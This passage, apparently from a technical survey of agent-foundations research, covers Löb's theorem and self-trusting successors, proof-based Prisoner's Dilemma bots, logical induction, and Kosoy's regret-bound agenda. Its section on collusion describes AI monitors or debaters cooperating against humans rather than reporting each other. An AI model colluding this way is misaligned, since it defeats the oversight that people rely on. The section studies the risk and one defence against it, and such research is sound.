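1. From the child's program, the parent can prove that if the child takes action $a$, then $T$ proves "$a$ is safe".
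2. The parent needs to conclude that if the child takes $a$, then $a$ *is* safe.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs $\Box(a \text{ is safe}) \to (a \text{ is safe})$.
4. It doesn't know which action the child will choose, so it needs this for every $a$, including "fly into a wall".
5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves that every action is safe, flying into a wall included.

If the child also relies on proofs about other matters, the parent needs $\Box P \to P$ for every statement $P$, and then $T$ proves everything, including 0 = 1. The Löbian obstacle is that a parent with a consistent proof system cannot in this way approve a child that uses the same system.

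One way around this obstacle is to give the child a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be PA, and let $T_1$ be PA together with the axioms "if $T_0$ proves $P$, then $P$", for every $P$. A parent using $T_1$ can approve a child using $T_0$ without contradiction. Adding more levels allows more generations, but each child can prove less than its parent, which is the reverse of what people want from a self-improving system. A parent that starts at $T_3$ can have a child, a grandchild and a great-grandchild, but the great-grandchild cannot approve any successor that reasons by proof.

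A trick called parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same system. Add to PA a symbol $\kappa$ that stands for some unspecified natural number, and an axiom that weakens each proved statement by one step:

$$\text{if } \kappa>0 \text{ and } \Box P(\kappa), \text{ then } P(\kappa-1).$$

Suppose the goal is "no accident for the next $\kappa$ days". The parent runs the machine on the first day and then hands over to the child, which acts only on a proof that there will be no accident for $\kappa$ days after the handover. The parent may conclude from the existence of that proof only that there will be no accident for $\kappa-1$ days. Adding the safe first day gives $\kappa$ days, which is what the parent had to show. The child can approve a grandchild by the same argument.

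Induction on $\kappa$ shows that the system is sound. If $\kappa=0$, the new axiom has no effect, so everything the system proves is true for $\kappa=0$. That makes the axiom true for $\kappa=1$, so everything the system proves is also true for $\kappa=1$, and so on. The trick works only for goals that the agent can count down in this way.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that announced the paper, calls such solutions partial and names two deeper gaps. Nobody had a good version for agents with limited computing power, and nobody could describe a probabilistic version. Learning more never removes a theorem, but it can lower a probability, so a child may later reject a conclusion that the parent relied on.

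Critics at the time doubted that the obstacle, or anything like it, would arise in practice. Defenders replied that they studied pure logic because theorems were easiest to prove there, and that many of the results carried over to messier settings. So far the critics' doubt looks reasonable, at least for neural networks, because developers judge a new model by testing it rather than by requiring a proof from its predecessor. The obstacle matters for anyone who wants a formal guarantee that still holds after a system improves itself.

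### Two programs that prove each other's cooperation

The theorem that keeps an agent from trusting its successor can also lead strangers to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so game theory predicts that both will defect.

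The prediction can fail when the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In the simplest example, each program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and a player who replaces their copy with a defecting program gets 1 instead of 2. But an extra space or comment in one program makes both defect.

Mihály Barász and colleagues studied a less fragile program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot looks for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

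What two FairBots do is much less obvious. Each seems to wait for the other to move first. To see that they cooperate, take two FairBots written in different programming languages. Let $A$ be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and $B$ the statement "the second cooperates with the first". From the two programs, PA can prove

$$A \leftrightarrow \Box B \qquad\text{and}\qquad B \leftrightarrow \Box A.$$

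Suppose that "$A$ and $B$" is provable. Then $B$ is provable, so the first FairBot finds a proof of it and cooperates, which makes $A$ true. Likewise, $A$ is provable, so $B$ is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves $\Box(A \text{ and } B) \to (A \text{ and } B)$. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "$A$ and $B$", so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

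FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also checks whether the opponent defects against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. When the opponent is a FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot will find no proof that the constant defector cooperates. PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot makes the second check in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

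### The gap in the bounded theorem

FairBot's search for a proof may never end, so nobody can run it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) defines a bounded version, FairBot$_k$, which searches all proofs of at most $k$ symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do against each other when $k$ is very large. All of them either answered that the copies would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

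Löb's original theorem doesn't settle the question, because a proof may exist but be too long. Critch needed a version that keeps track of length. Write $\Box_n P$ for "$P$ has a proof of at most $n$ symbols", let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $f$ be a computable function that grows fast enough. In an efficient proof system, anything that grows faster than every multiple of $\log k$ will do. Critch's theorem, in its 2016 form, was this:

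$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big), \text{ then for some } \hat k,\ \vdash \forall k>\hat k,\; p(k).$$

Let $p(k)$ be the statement "two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate" and let $f(k)=k$. If $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so the premise holds. Therefore, the copies cooperate for large enough $k$.

A journal published the theorem in 2019 with a gap in its proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap in July 2026, during Levine's audit of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July. Levine calls the missing condition "internal domination", which probably means that the proof system must itself be able to *prove* that $f$ grows fast enough. The 2016 proof takes the fact that $f(k)$ eventually exceeds a sum of smaller terms and uses it inside the proof system,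 although a true inequality need not be provable there.

A short example shows that the theorem is false without such a condition. Let $f(k)=k$, except that $f(k)=0$ if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. In a consistent system the exception never occurs, so $f(k)$ always equals $k$ and grows quickly. The system can also prove that 0 = 1 has no proof of at most $f(k)$ symbols. If 0 = 1 has no proof of at most $k$ symbols, this holds because $f(k)=k$. Otherwise $f(k)=0$, and no proof has 0 symbols. So the theorem's premise holds when $p(k)$ is 0 = 1, and the theorem would imply that the system proves 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do. The condition excludes this example because the system cannot prove that the exception never occurs, and so cannot prove that $f$ grows.

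FairBot$_k$ itself uses $f(k)=k$, so its case can be repaired, and researchers have since checked a repaired version by computer. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, gave the first Lean version of this kind of game theory, with nine programs and proofs of how each fares against the others. An automated pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 results again on its own. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) then built a version on PA. They proved bounded Löb for $f(k)=k$ and used it to show that two FairBot$_k$ programs cooperate. Critch had assumed that the system could check a proof in a number of steps proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker, polynomial bound for their system and showed that it is enough. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean, and Lean's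 kernel checked every theorem.

The repaired theorem still gives no explicit threshold for how large $k$ must be, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem. A program that searches blindly might be unable to reach even a small threshold, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about $10^{170}$ strings of length 100. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches would be impractical.

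### From cooperation to collusion

Their system settled how FairBot$_k$ plays against CupodBot, a question Critch and two co-authors had left open. CupodBot is FairBot$_k$ with the actions exchanged, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length. The programs must therefore choose opposite actions. FairBot$_k$ never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot$_k$ defects and CupodBot cooperates.

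Other pairings remain undecided because some programs cooperate only when their own proof search fails. To cooperate with one of these, FairBot$_k$ must prove, in at most $k$ symbols, that some other statement has no proof of $k$ symbols. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no contradiction up to a given length. PrudentBot could deal with this difficulty by moving to a stronger system, but the only option for a program with a fixed budget is a larger budget.

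Cooperation between programs can be bad for AI safety. Developers may set one AI system to oversee another, or have two argue so that each exposes the other's mistakes. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means colluding against the humans. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds became more common. When the programs could read all of each other's code, every population ended in full cooperation. The programs generally cooperated less when they had less information about their opponents.

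They also proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the equilibria are the same as in the ordinary game, so both defect. This suggests that developers could discourage collusion by limiting what AI systems know about each other. But the simulations concern small programs that share a formal language, and nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will cooperate. Simulating an opponent is more practical for such systems. Levine describes programs that run the opponent's code and respond to the result. They occasionally act without simulating, so that two of them don't simulate each other for ever.

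### Prices for unproved statements

FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or doesn't. An agent that must act before finding a proof needs a degree of confidence instead, such as a probability of 0.8 that its opponent will cooperate. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what an agent already believes. The ten-thousandth digit of π follows from the definition of π, so an ideal reasoner would never be unsure of it, but real reasoners are unsure until they calculate it.

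In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed an answer based on a market. Each mathematical sentence $\varphi$ has a share that pays 1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the share has a price $\mathbb P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1, which serves as the reasoner's probability for $\varphi$. A deductive process slowly publishes proved statements. A trader is a program that uses the day's prices to determine what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

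A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. These gains and losses are calculated by valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that the published statements still allow. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose the sentences are "the digit of π at position 10 is a 7", "the digit at position 100 is a 7", and so on for each power of ten. No known method can compute these digits in the time an efficient trader has. As far as anyone can tell, one sentence in ten is true. If the prices stayed at 0.05, a trader could buy one share in each of a thousand sentences for 50. About a hundred of the shares would pay 1 each, for a profit of about 50. By making small purchases and waiting for the deductive process to settle them before buying more, the trader could limit its losses while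 its profits grew without bound. The criterion forbids this, so the prices cannot stay at 0.05. If they stayed at 0.15, a trader could make the same profit by selling. The prices must therefore approach 0.1. If somebody invented a fast way to compute the digits, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to move close to 0 or 1.

The same kind of argument shows that every price converges. If the price of one sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 0.2 each time. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it has to increase its order gradually as the price falls instead of switching from nothing to a whole share at 0.4. This makes the proof longer, but the profit would still be unlimited.

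Suitable prices can be found because a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. In a market with one sentence and one trader, if the trader would buy even at a price of 1, the price can be set at 1, because a share never pays more than that and the trader cannot profit. If the trader would sell even at 0, the price can be set at 0. Otherwise the trader does not buy at 1 or sell at 0, so by continuity there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells. For many sentences, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

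The full algorithm handles all efficient traders together.

1. Put the traders in a list, and on day $n$ consider the first $n$ of them.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any order that could lose more than the budget. Combine the traders into one firm, with less weight on those further down the list, so that the total budget is finite.
3. Search for prices at which the firm's orders for the day gain at most $2^{-n}$, whichever sentences turn out to be true.
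4. Publish those prices and go on to the next day.

The firm's total gain can never exceed $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 1$. If one trader could exploit the prices, its share of the firm's profits would grow without limit while the other traders could lose only a finite amount, so the firm would gain more than 1. Therefore no trader can exploit the prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, states the general result that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process.

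This one criterion has many consequences:

- In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. For example, the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
- A sentence that the deductive process never proves or disproves ends with a price strictly between 0 and 1.
- If an efficient program can generate a list of theorems, their prices approach 1 along the list, even when the proofs appear much later. The market learns the pattern before it sees the proofs.
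- The prices learn to describe themselves. A sentence such as "today's price of $\varphi$ is above 0.6" gets a price near 1 when it is true, except when the price is too close to 0.6 to tell.
- If the reasoner supposes that its *future* price for $\varphi$ will be above 0.8, its present price for $\varphi$, given that supposition, is roughly at least 0.8.

The last of these consequences bears on the Löbian obstacle. A consistent proof system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, but a logical inductor can give high probability to the beliefs it will hold after more computation. This provides some of the trust that a parent needs in its child, but it doesn't complete the tiling programme. The child may be a different program with different evidence, and an agent can't choose an action from prices alone, because it still has to work out what would happen if it took the \$10.

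Nobody could run the algorithm for long, because step 3 considers every way in which the traded sentences might be true or false, and a thousand sentences allow about $10^{301}$ combinations. The guarantee also concerns only the long run. Replacing the first million days of prices with nonsense would still leave a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in that time. Logical induction clearly describes good reasoning about unproved statements in the limit, as Shannon's exhaustive search did for chess, but no practical algorithm comparable to Deep Blue has followed.

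### After MIRI

MIRI, which had argued for this mathematics longer than any other organisation, no longer leads the work. In a strategy update of January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that the world needed to halt the development of the most advanced AI. That judgement about timing does not affect whether the theorems are correct. The agent foundations team left the institute later in 2024.

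The work continues in several places. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, wrote up condensation, a theory of how an agent's concepts form. That year Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer characterised the equilibria that simulating programs can reach. Duclaux and several of his colleagues work at ETH Zürich and EuroSafeAI, neither of which grew out of MIRI. They cite a Lean library by A. M. Berns that formalises the 2014 agents, which search without a limit on proof length. Researchers extending these results can now start from statements and proofs that a computer has checked, which MIRI's team did not have in 2014.

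## The learning-theoretic agenda: safety as a bound on regret

A logical inductor's prices become reasonable in the long run, but there is no useful bound on how long this takes, and the prices don't specify how an agent should act. Vanessa Kosoy, who works at the Technion, wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals and how fast it learns to. She first described her programme in 2018, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) reports on its later form. The programme draws on computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time learning takes, and on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

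Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI works much like Soares's program for the indestructible box, with every possible program as a hypothesis about the world. No computer could run AIXI, and Kosoy's agenda is largely a list of its other flaws. She hopes that repairing AIXI will produce a definition of an intelligent agent and then of an aligned one.

### What a regret bound promises

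If $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $T$ steps in environment $\mu$, then the regret of $\pi$ is its shortfall against the best policy for $\mu$:

$$R_\mu(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\mu(\pi')-V_\mu(\pi).$$

The comparison is demanding because choosing the best policy $\pi'$ may require knowing $\mu$ from the start. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on $R_\mu(\pi)$ that holds for every environment $\mu$ in some class. The bound is useful if it grows more slowly than $T$, since the average regret per step then shrinks towards zero. A class that allows such a bound is called learnable.

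An agent faces two slot machines, one that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.4, and doesn't know which is which. If it tries each 100 times and then stays with the one that paid more, it loses 20 on average during the trial, because it spends 100 rounds on a machine that is worse by 0.2. It then has about a 0.2% chance of choosing the wrong machine, which adds roughly 4 to the average loss over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is therefore about 24, compared with 1,000 for an agent that keeps picking at random. Machines that pay nearly the same are harder to tell apart, but the agent also loses less by choosing the wrong one. In the worst case, the regret of a good method over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, which is 100 for 10,000 rounds and 1,000 for a million.

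A Bayesian agent such as AIXI does best on average over its hypotheses, but this guarantees little about how well it does in the environment it is actually in. Kosoy wants a bound on regret that holds in each environment separately. If the reward measures what the user wants, such a bound is also an alignment guarantee, because the AI would serve the user almost as well as an AI that knew the environment from the start. Most of the difficulty is in making the reward measure what the user wants, but the bound is also hard to prove.

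### Traps

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. In environment X, button A leads to a state with reward 0 forever, and button B leads to one with reward 1 at every step. In environment Y, the buttons are swapped. If the agent presses A with probability $q$, its regret over $T$ steps is about $qT$ in X and $(1-q)T$ in Y. The two add up to $T$, so the larger is at least $T/2$ whatever $q$ is. Increasing $T$ doesn't help, because the agent can learn which environment it is in only by pressing a button, and it can't undo that choice.

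An action with irrevocable consequences like these is called a trap. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on what Kosoy's theory can prove, points out that the real world is full of traps, most notably death. AIXI's hypotheses include both X and Y, so no agent can have a useful regret bound over all of them. Most theorems about learning agents assume that every mistake can be undone. This assumption removes much of the AI safety problem, since Kosoy counts attacks on the user, tampering with the reward and harmful self-modification as traps.

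The agent could instead choose the policy with the highest expected utility over X and Y. But when there are traps, even approximating that policy is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This is true even for a small number of hypotheses with no randomness in them.

One of Kosoy's proposals is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent sometimes hands control to a human adviser and watches. If the adviser knows which button is safe, the agent lets the adviser press it and incurs no regret. Kosoy proved regret bounds assuming that the adviser avoids traps and takes the best action at least some of the time. Critics doubted this assumption, because an AI might be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to someone who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem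 and suggested, without a formal analysis, that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning. The AI would learn to imitate the diary as well as the actions, so the adviser would have an explanation of the reactor to read when taking over.

Her status report describes another approach, in which the agent starts with actions known to be safe and uses them to discover more. Its performance is compared only with what it could have discovered this way. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't help with the two buttons, where no action is known to be safe.

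Regret can be large even without traps. Suppose a terminal gives reward only after the agent enters the right password of 20 binary digits. A wrong guess takes only a few seconds and the password contains only 20 bits of information, but finding it takes about half a million guesses on average. So a general bound can't depend only on how much there is to learn and how long it takes to recover from a mistake. Kosoy would like to treat finding the password as luck, so that failing to find it doesn't count against the agent, but how to define luck as separate from knowledge in this way is still an open problem.

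### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

The bounds so far also assume that the agent's environment is one of its hypotheses. This assumption, which learning theorists call realizability, fails for any agent smaller than its world. It also fails when the world contains similar agents, because two agents that try to predict each other by full simulation never finish.

*Performance guarantees* shows that an agent with low regret on a broad set of hypotheses can still do badly outside it. Suppose action A incurs a loss of 1, action B incurs none, and the agent sees a 0 or a 1 after each action. Each of its hypotheses is a slot machine, in which an action produces a 1 with some fixed probability, regardless of the past. One policy is to play A as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch to B for ever once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, the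 expected total loss is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, and on any slot machine it is at most about 2.2. The policy therefore has an excellent regret bound, but in a world where the observations really do alternate, it loses 1 at every step.

Adding the alternating world to the hypotheses leaves the same problem with other sequences. An agent that has learned to handle every hidden machine with finitely many states may still fail on a sequence with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square above 1. The sequence follows a fixed rule, but all the agent's hypotheses make it extremely unlikely, so the regret bound does not constrain the agent's behaviour when it appears.

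The same essay shows that choosing the policy that does best on average doesn't solve this problem either. In its example, the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long period of reward if the agent keeps taking a low-reward action until some later turn. The promise is false, and it is followed by a new message with an apology and a bigger promise. If the agent's prior gives little weight to any explanation of the Morse code except that the message is true, the agent complies repeatedly and may waste a substantial part of its life.

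These failures look contrived, and *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* admits this about the first one. Training might never produce such a policy, but a guarantee has to exclude it. The essay argues that researchers must rule out weird failure modes directly before they have any chance of proving a regret bound, which would mean studying particular algorithms first. Kosoy instead starts by deciding what an agent should guarantee, then looks for an algorithm that meets that guarantee.

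### Infra-Bayesianism

Her answer to non-realizability is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. A hypothesis no longer has to describe the world completely. It says what it can and leaves the rest open, so it corresponds to a whole set of probability distributions. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set $K$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in K}\ \mathbb E_{P,\pi}[U],$$

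where $\mathbb E_{P,\pi}[U]$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$ if $P$ is the true distribution.

Suppose that a bet pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A Bayesian agent has to average over the range, and if it arrives at 0.45, it will prefer the bet to a sure 0.4. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at its worst case, 0.3, and takes the sure 0.4. The opposite bet, which pays 1 whenever the first one loses, has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, so the agent values it at 0.4. The agent values the pair at 1, because exactly one of the bets always pays. Ordinary expected values would add up to the value of the pair, but these fall short by 0.3, which is how much more the agent would pay for either bet if it already held the other as a hedge.

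Economists have studied this rule for decades, and Kosoy credits them and decision theorists with the basic ideas in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She adds learning by giving an agent many such sets as hypotheses. The agent must discover which is true, and it assumes the worst only about what the true hypothesis leaves open, so it is less pessimistic than the bet suggests. If it also has the hypothesis that the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and that hypothesis is correct, it must learn to take the bet or lose at least 0.1 per round.

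This rules out the odd policy if the agent is given one more hypothesis, that anything may appear on the screen. The alternating world fits this hypothesis, and an agent that always plays B is certain to lose nothing. A policy that loses 1 at every step in the alternating world therefore has a regret of $T$ on this hypothesis, and no useful regret bound would allow it.

The gain comes from redefining regret so that the agent competes with the best payoff that the true hypothesis can guarantee. If the agent can know only that the bet pays between 0.3 and 0.6, taking the sure 0.4 every time counts as no regret, even if the bet was paying 0.6 all along and the agent missed 0.2 per round. *Performance guarantees* concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", but adds that the theory may well bring researchers closer to the question. That verdict seems fair,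 because the value of a guarantee depends on how specific the agent's true hypotheses are, and nobody has yet shown that a practical agent would have informative ones.

### Results since 2024

By 2023 the theory had a rule for updating such beliefs. It is harder to find than Bayes's rule, because updating every distribution in the set separately can lead an agent to abandon a plan that was best when the agent made it. Regret bounds followed in 2024, when Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* proved a bound of about $\sqrt T$ for a large class of hypotheses about a generalized slot machine. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the bounds to a much wider setting that includes reinforcement learning with few states. Neither paper showed that a computer could do the learning in a reasonable time.

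Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an efficient learner for one case in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The learner repeatedly picks an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward that depends linearly on both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. For example, a firm with two shops might know that raising its price by 1 lowers average total sales by a fixed amount, but not know the amount or how sales will divide between the shops. It has to learn the amount, while an adversary may choose a new division each day.

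Their first algorithm works in blocks of $n$ rounds.

1. The learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it regards as possible for each action. The set starts out small.
2. It picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best, and repeats it for the whole block. Because the set is small, this worst case tends to be too optimistic, which makes the learner try actions that might turn out well.
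3. If the average outcome of the block falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it. Otherwise it leaves the set alone.

A block that surprises the learner may add up to about $n$ to the regret, but each surprise enlarges the set so much that there can be only about $\log n$ of them. In the other blocks the learner gets nearly what it expected, apart from random error of about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is therefore about $n+T/\sqrt n$. The best block length is $T^{2/3}$, which gives a regret on the order of 10,000 for a million rounds. A second algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current set is strong enough. This reduces the regret to about $\sqrt T$, or 1,000, and no learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak proved the first bound mostly by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working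 from their notes, found the improvement.

The efficient case is narrow because actions and outcomes must each fill a ball, the higher-dimensional version of a disc. If the outcomes instead fill a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a fixed list of possibilities, the problem becomes NP-hard. This is a limitation because an agent that observes one of several distinct signals would naturally need a simplex. The difficulty in that case is planning, since even a learner that knew the true hypothesis could not quickly find the best action. In other cases, planning is easy but learning is hard.

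In another recent paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy studies a learner that may give several answers at once, and counts as correct if one of them is right and none is predictably wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements the theory in working agents for small, finite problems. Agents designed to maximise their worst-case performance ought to beat classical ones on that measure, so the result mainly shows that the theory can be implemented.

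### From agents to a user's goals

Regret bounds describe how well an AI pursues a given goal. To use them for alignment, Kosoy needs a way to find out the user's goals. She proposes defining mathematically what it means for a system to have a goal, then applying that definition to the user.

The definition gives a score for how much of an agent a system is. For each possible goal and set of beliefs about the world, it takes the length of the shortest program that would pursue the goal at least as well as the system does, then subtracts the length of the description of the goal and beliefs. The score is roughly the largest of these differences.

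Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program needs at least a million bits to play chess as well as a certain machine, and that 5,000 bits are enough to describe the goal of winning at chess. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the machine a score of at least 995,000. If we instead say that its goal is to make exactly the moves it makes, describing that goal takes about as many bits as the machine itself, so the difference is about zero. A rock also scores about zero, because a trivial program is just as good at lying still. Kosoy uses this subtraction to answer Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem. She agrees that behaviour alone fits countless goals, but adds the assumption that a contrived goal is a bad explanation.

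Her alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, uses this score in four steps.

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Identify the user. The AI might start up in a room with one person, who reads its screen while it watches them through a camera. No other agent then affects the AI, and is affected by it, so quickly and directly.
3. Infer the user's goals from what the user was like before the AI had any influence. The AI then gains nothing by changing the user into somebody easier to please.
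4. Choose the policy that best serves those goals, averaged over the hypotheses.

"Physicalist" means that the hypotheses describe which computations the universe is running, instead of what the AI's sensors will report. Kosoy adopted this approach partly because of an attack that Paul Christiano described, in which a hostile intelligence simulates our AI and controls what it sees to steer its behaviour. An AI whose hypotheses centred on its own viewpoint might come to believe it was in such a simulation, while its user had no reason to think so. In a physicalist theory, a simulation good enough to fool the AI would have to include the user too, so the AI and the user should find the simulation hypothesis equally plausible. Kosoy informally conjectures that two physicalist agents that start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence will end up with similar beliefs.

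The steps have very different standing.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No agent has a useful regret bound over all computable environments | Theorem |
| With an adviser who avoids traps, an agent can have low regret | Theorem, given strong assumptions about the adviser |
| An efficient learner achieves about $\sqrt T$ regret in linear problems with balls | Theorem (2026) |
| An efficient agent can learn hypotheses rich enough for the real world | Open problem |
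| The behaviour of an ideal agent determines its goal, apart from differences that don't matter | Conjecture; the first version was false |
| Physicalist agents with shared evidence come to agree | Informal conjecture |
| Physicalist Superimitation is aligned | Proposal, not yet precise enough to prove |

Inferring goals poses two problems more fundamental than missing proofs. An AI can presumably infer goals exactly only from a perfect agent, which would have no use for an assistant. The AI will infer somewhat wrong goals from an imperfect agent, and the error may cancel the benefit of its greater ability. Kosoy hopes to model the AI as an agent with the same goals and a faster computer, but she has no theorem showing that the benefit outweighs the error.

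The other difficulty is that physicalist agents, as first defined, could not regard any computation as bad. The AI therefore could not adopt a user's preference against, for example, simulating someone being tortured. Kosoy called this by far the biggest issue with the framework and has since sketched a solution. If that solution fails, the AI would serve its user faithfully in other respects but would not try to prevent some of the things the user most wants to prevent.

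Kosoy doesn't try to build in a willingness to be corrected, which she considers an unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalize. This makes her plan depend heavily on step 3, because an AI that has inferred the wrong goals has no separate reason to let anybody stop it.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious complaint is that nobody trains AI systems this way, and no known regret bound of this kind covers a network trained by gradient descent. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning already does what her theory asks for, by favouring simple hypotheses that are rich enough for the real world and can be computed efficiently. Nobody has proved this, though a proof would connect the agenda to current systems. She reasonably gives that work low priority, partly because many academics already study the theory of deep learning (she mentions singular learning theory as one approach)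 and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone can make it safe.

She also argues that a theory can be useful before anybody uses it to build anything, since engineers reason better about engines once they have words such as "heat" and "entropy". Thermodynamics helps engineers in this way because it describes the engines people have. Regret bounds will do the same for AI only if trained networks turn out to resemble the agents in the theorems.

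Others object that people are not rational agents and have no utility function to infer. Kosoy answers that people who learn they have been irrational usually want to change, which suggests that the irrationality comes from noise or limited thinking rather than from their values. She adds that anyone who asks whether an AI is "aligned" already assumes that people have values for it to be aligned with. Those values are not perfectly defined, but neither is the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

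The comparison works if the vagueness is small, since astronomers who draw the sun's edge in slightly different places get almost the same centre. We don't know whether slightly different definitions of agency would give almost the same human goals, and a powerful optimiser could turn a small difference into a large one. Kosoy responds to such doubts by developing the simple model first and seeing where it fails.

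In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours people had put in, but that most of the work was still ahead. Her plan includes an intermediate stage at which the design would be usable if all other AI development stopped and its builders had a hundred years.

Her remedy was to recruit, because the agenda has many problems that people can work on separately. When she reviewed its progress about a year and a half later, she still named the shortage of competent researchers as the bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra's improvement to the bandit bound suggests that this shortage may now ease, at least for problems already stated precisely, such as those in the upper rows of the table. For Physicalist Superimitation, researchers would first have to settle what theorem to prove.

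## Theorems about what a capable agent must represent

Kosoy defines an ideal agent and asks how well it could do. Other researchers start from an agent that already does well and work out what it must know. Their results bear on how to give a machine human goals, because those goals concern things in people's picture of the world, which the machine may not share. Soares's diamond program ran into this problem. If competence requires an accurate world model, and if people can translate the machine's concepts into their own, then they can at least specify what they want in terms of that model.

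In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove something closer to that title and point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. The 1970 theorem shows only that some best regulator chooses its action by applying a fixed rule to the system's state, and a regulator that always does the same thing fits that description.

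### What a change of treatment reveals

Levine illustrates their method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose that treatment A cures 80% of patients when a hidden variable is 1 and 20% when it is 0, while treatment B always cures 50%. Researchers tell the agent that they have set the variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$, and they watch what it prescribes. A's chance of a cure is

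$$0.8\,\alpha + 0.2\,(1-\alpha) = 0.2 + 0.6\,\alpha,$$

so an optimal agent switches from B to A at $\alpha = 0.5$. An observer who doesn't know the cure rates, but sees the switch, learns one equation: A's two cure rates average out to B's. That isn't enough to find them, because an agent that believed in rates of 90% and 10% would switch at the same point.

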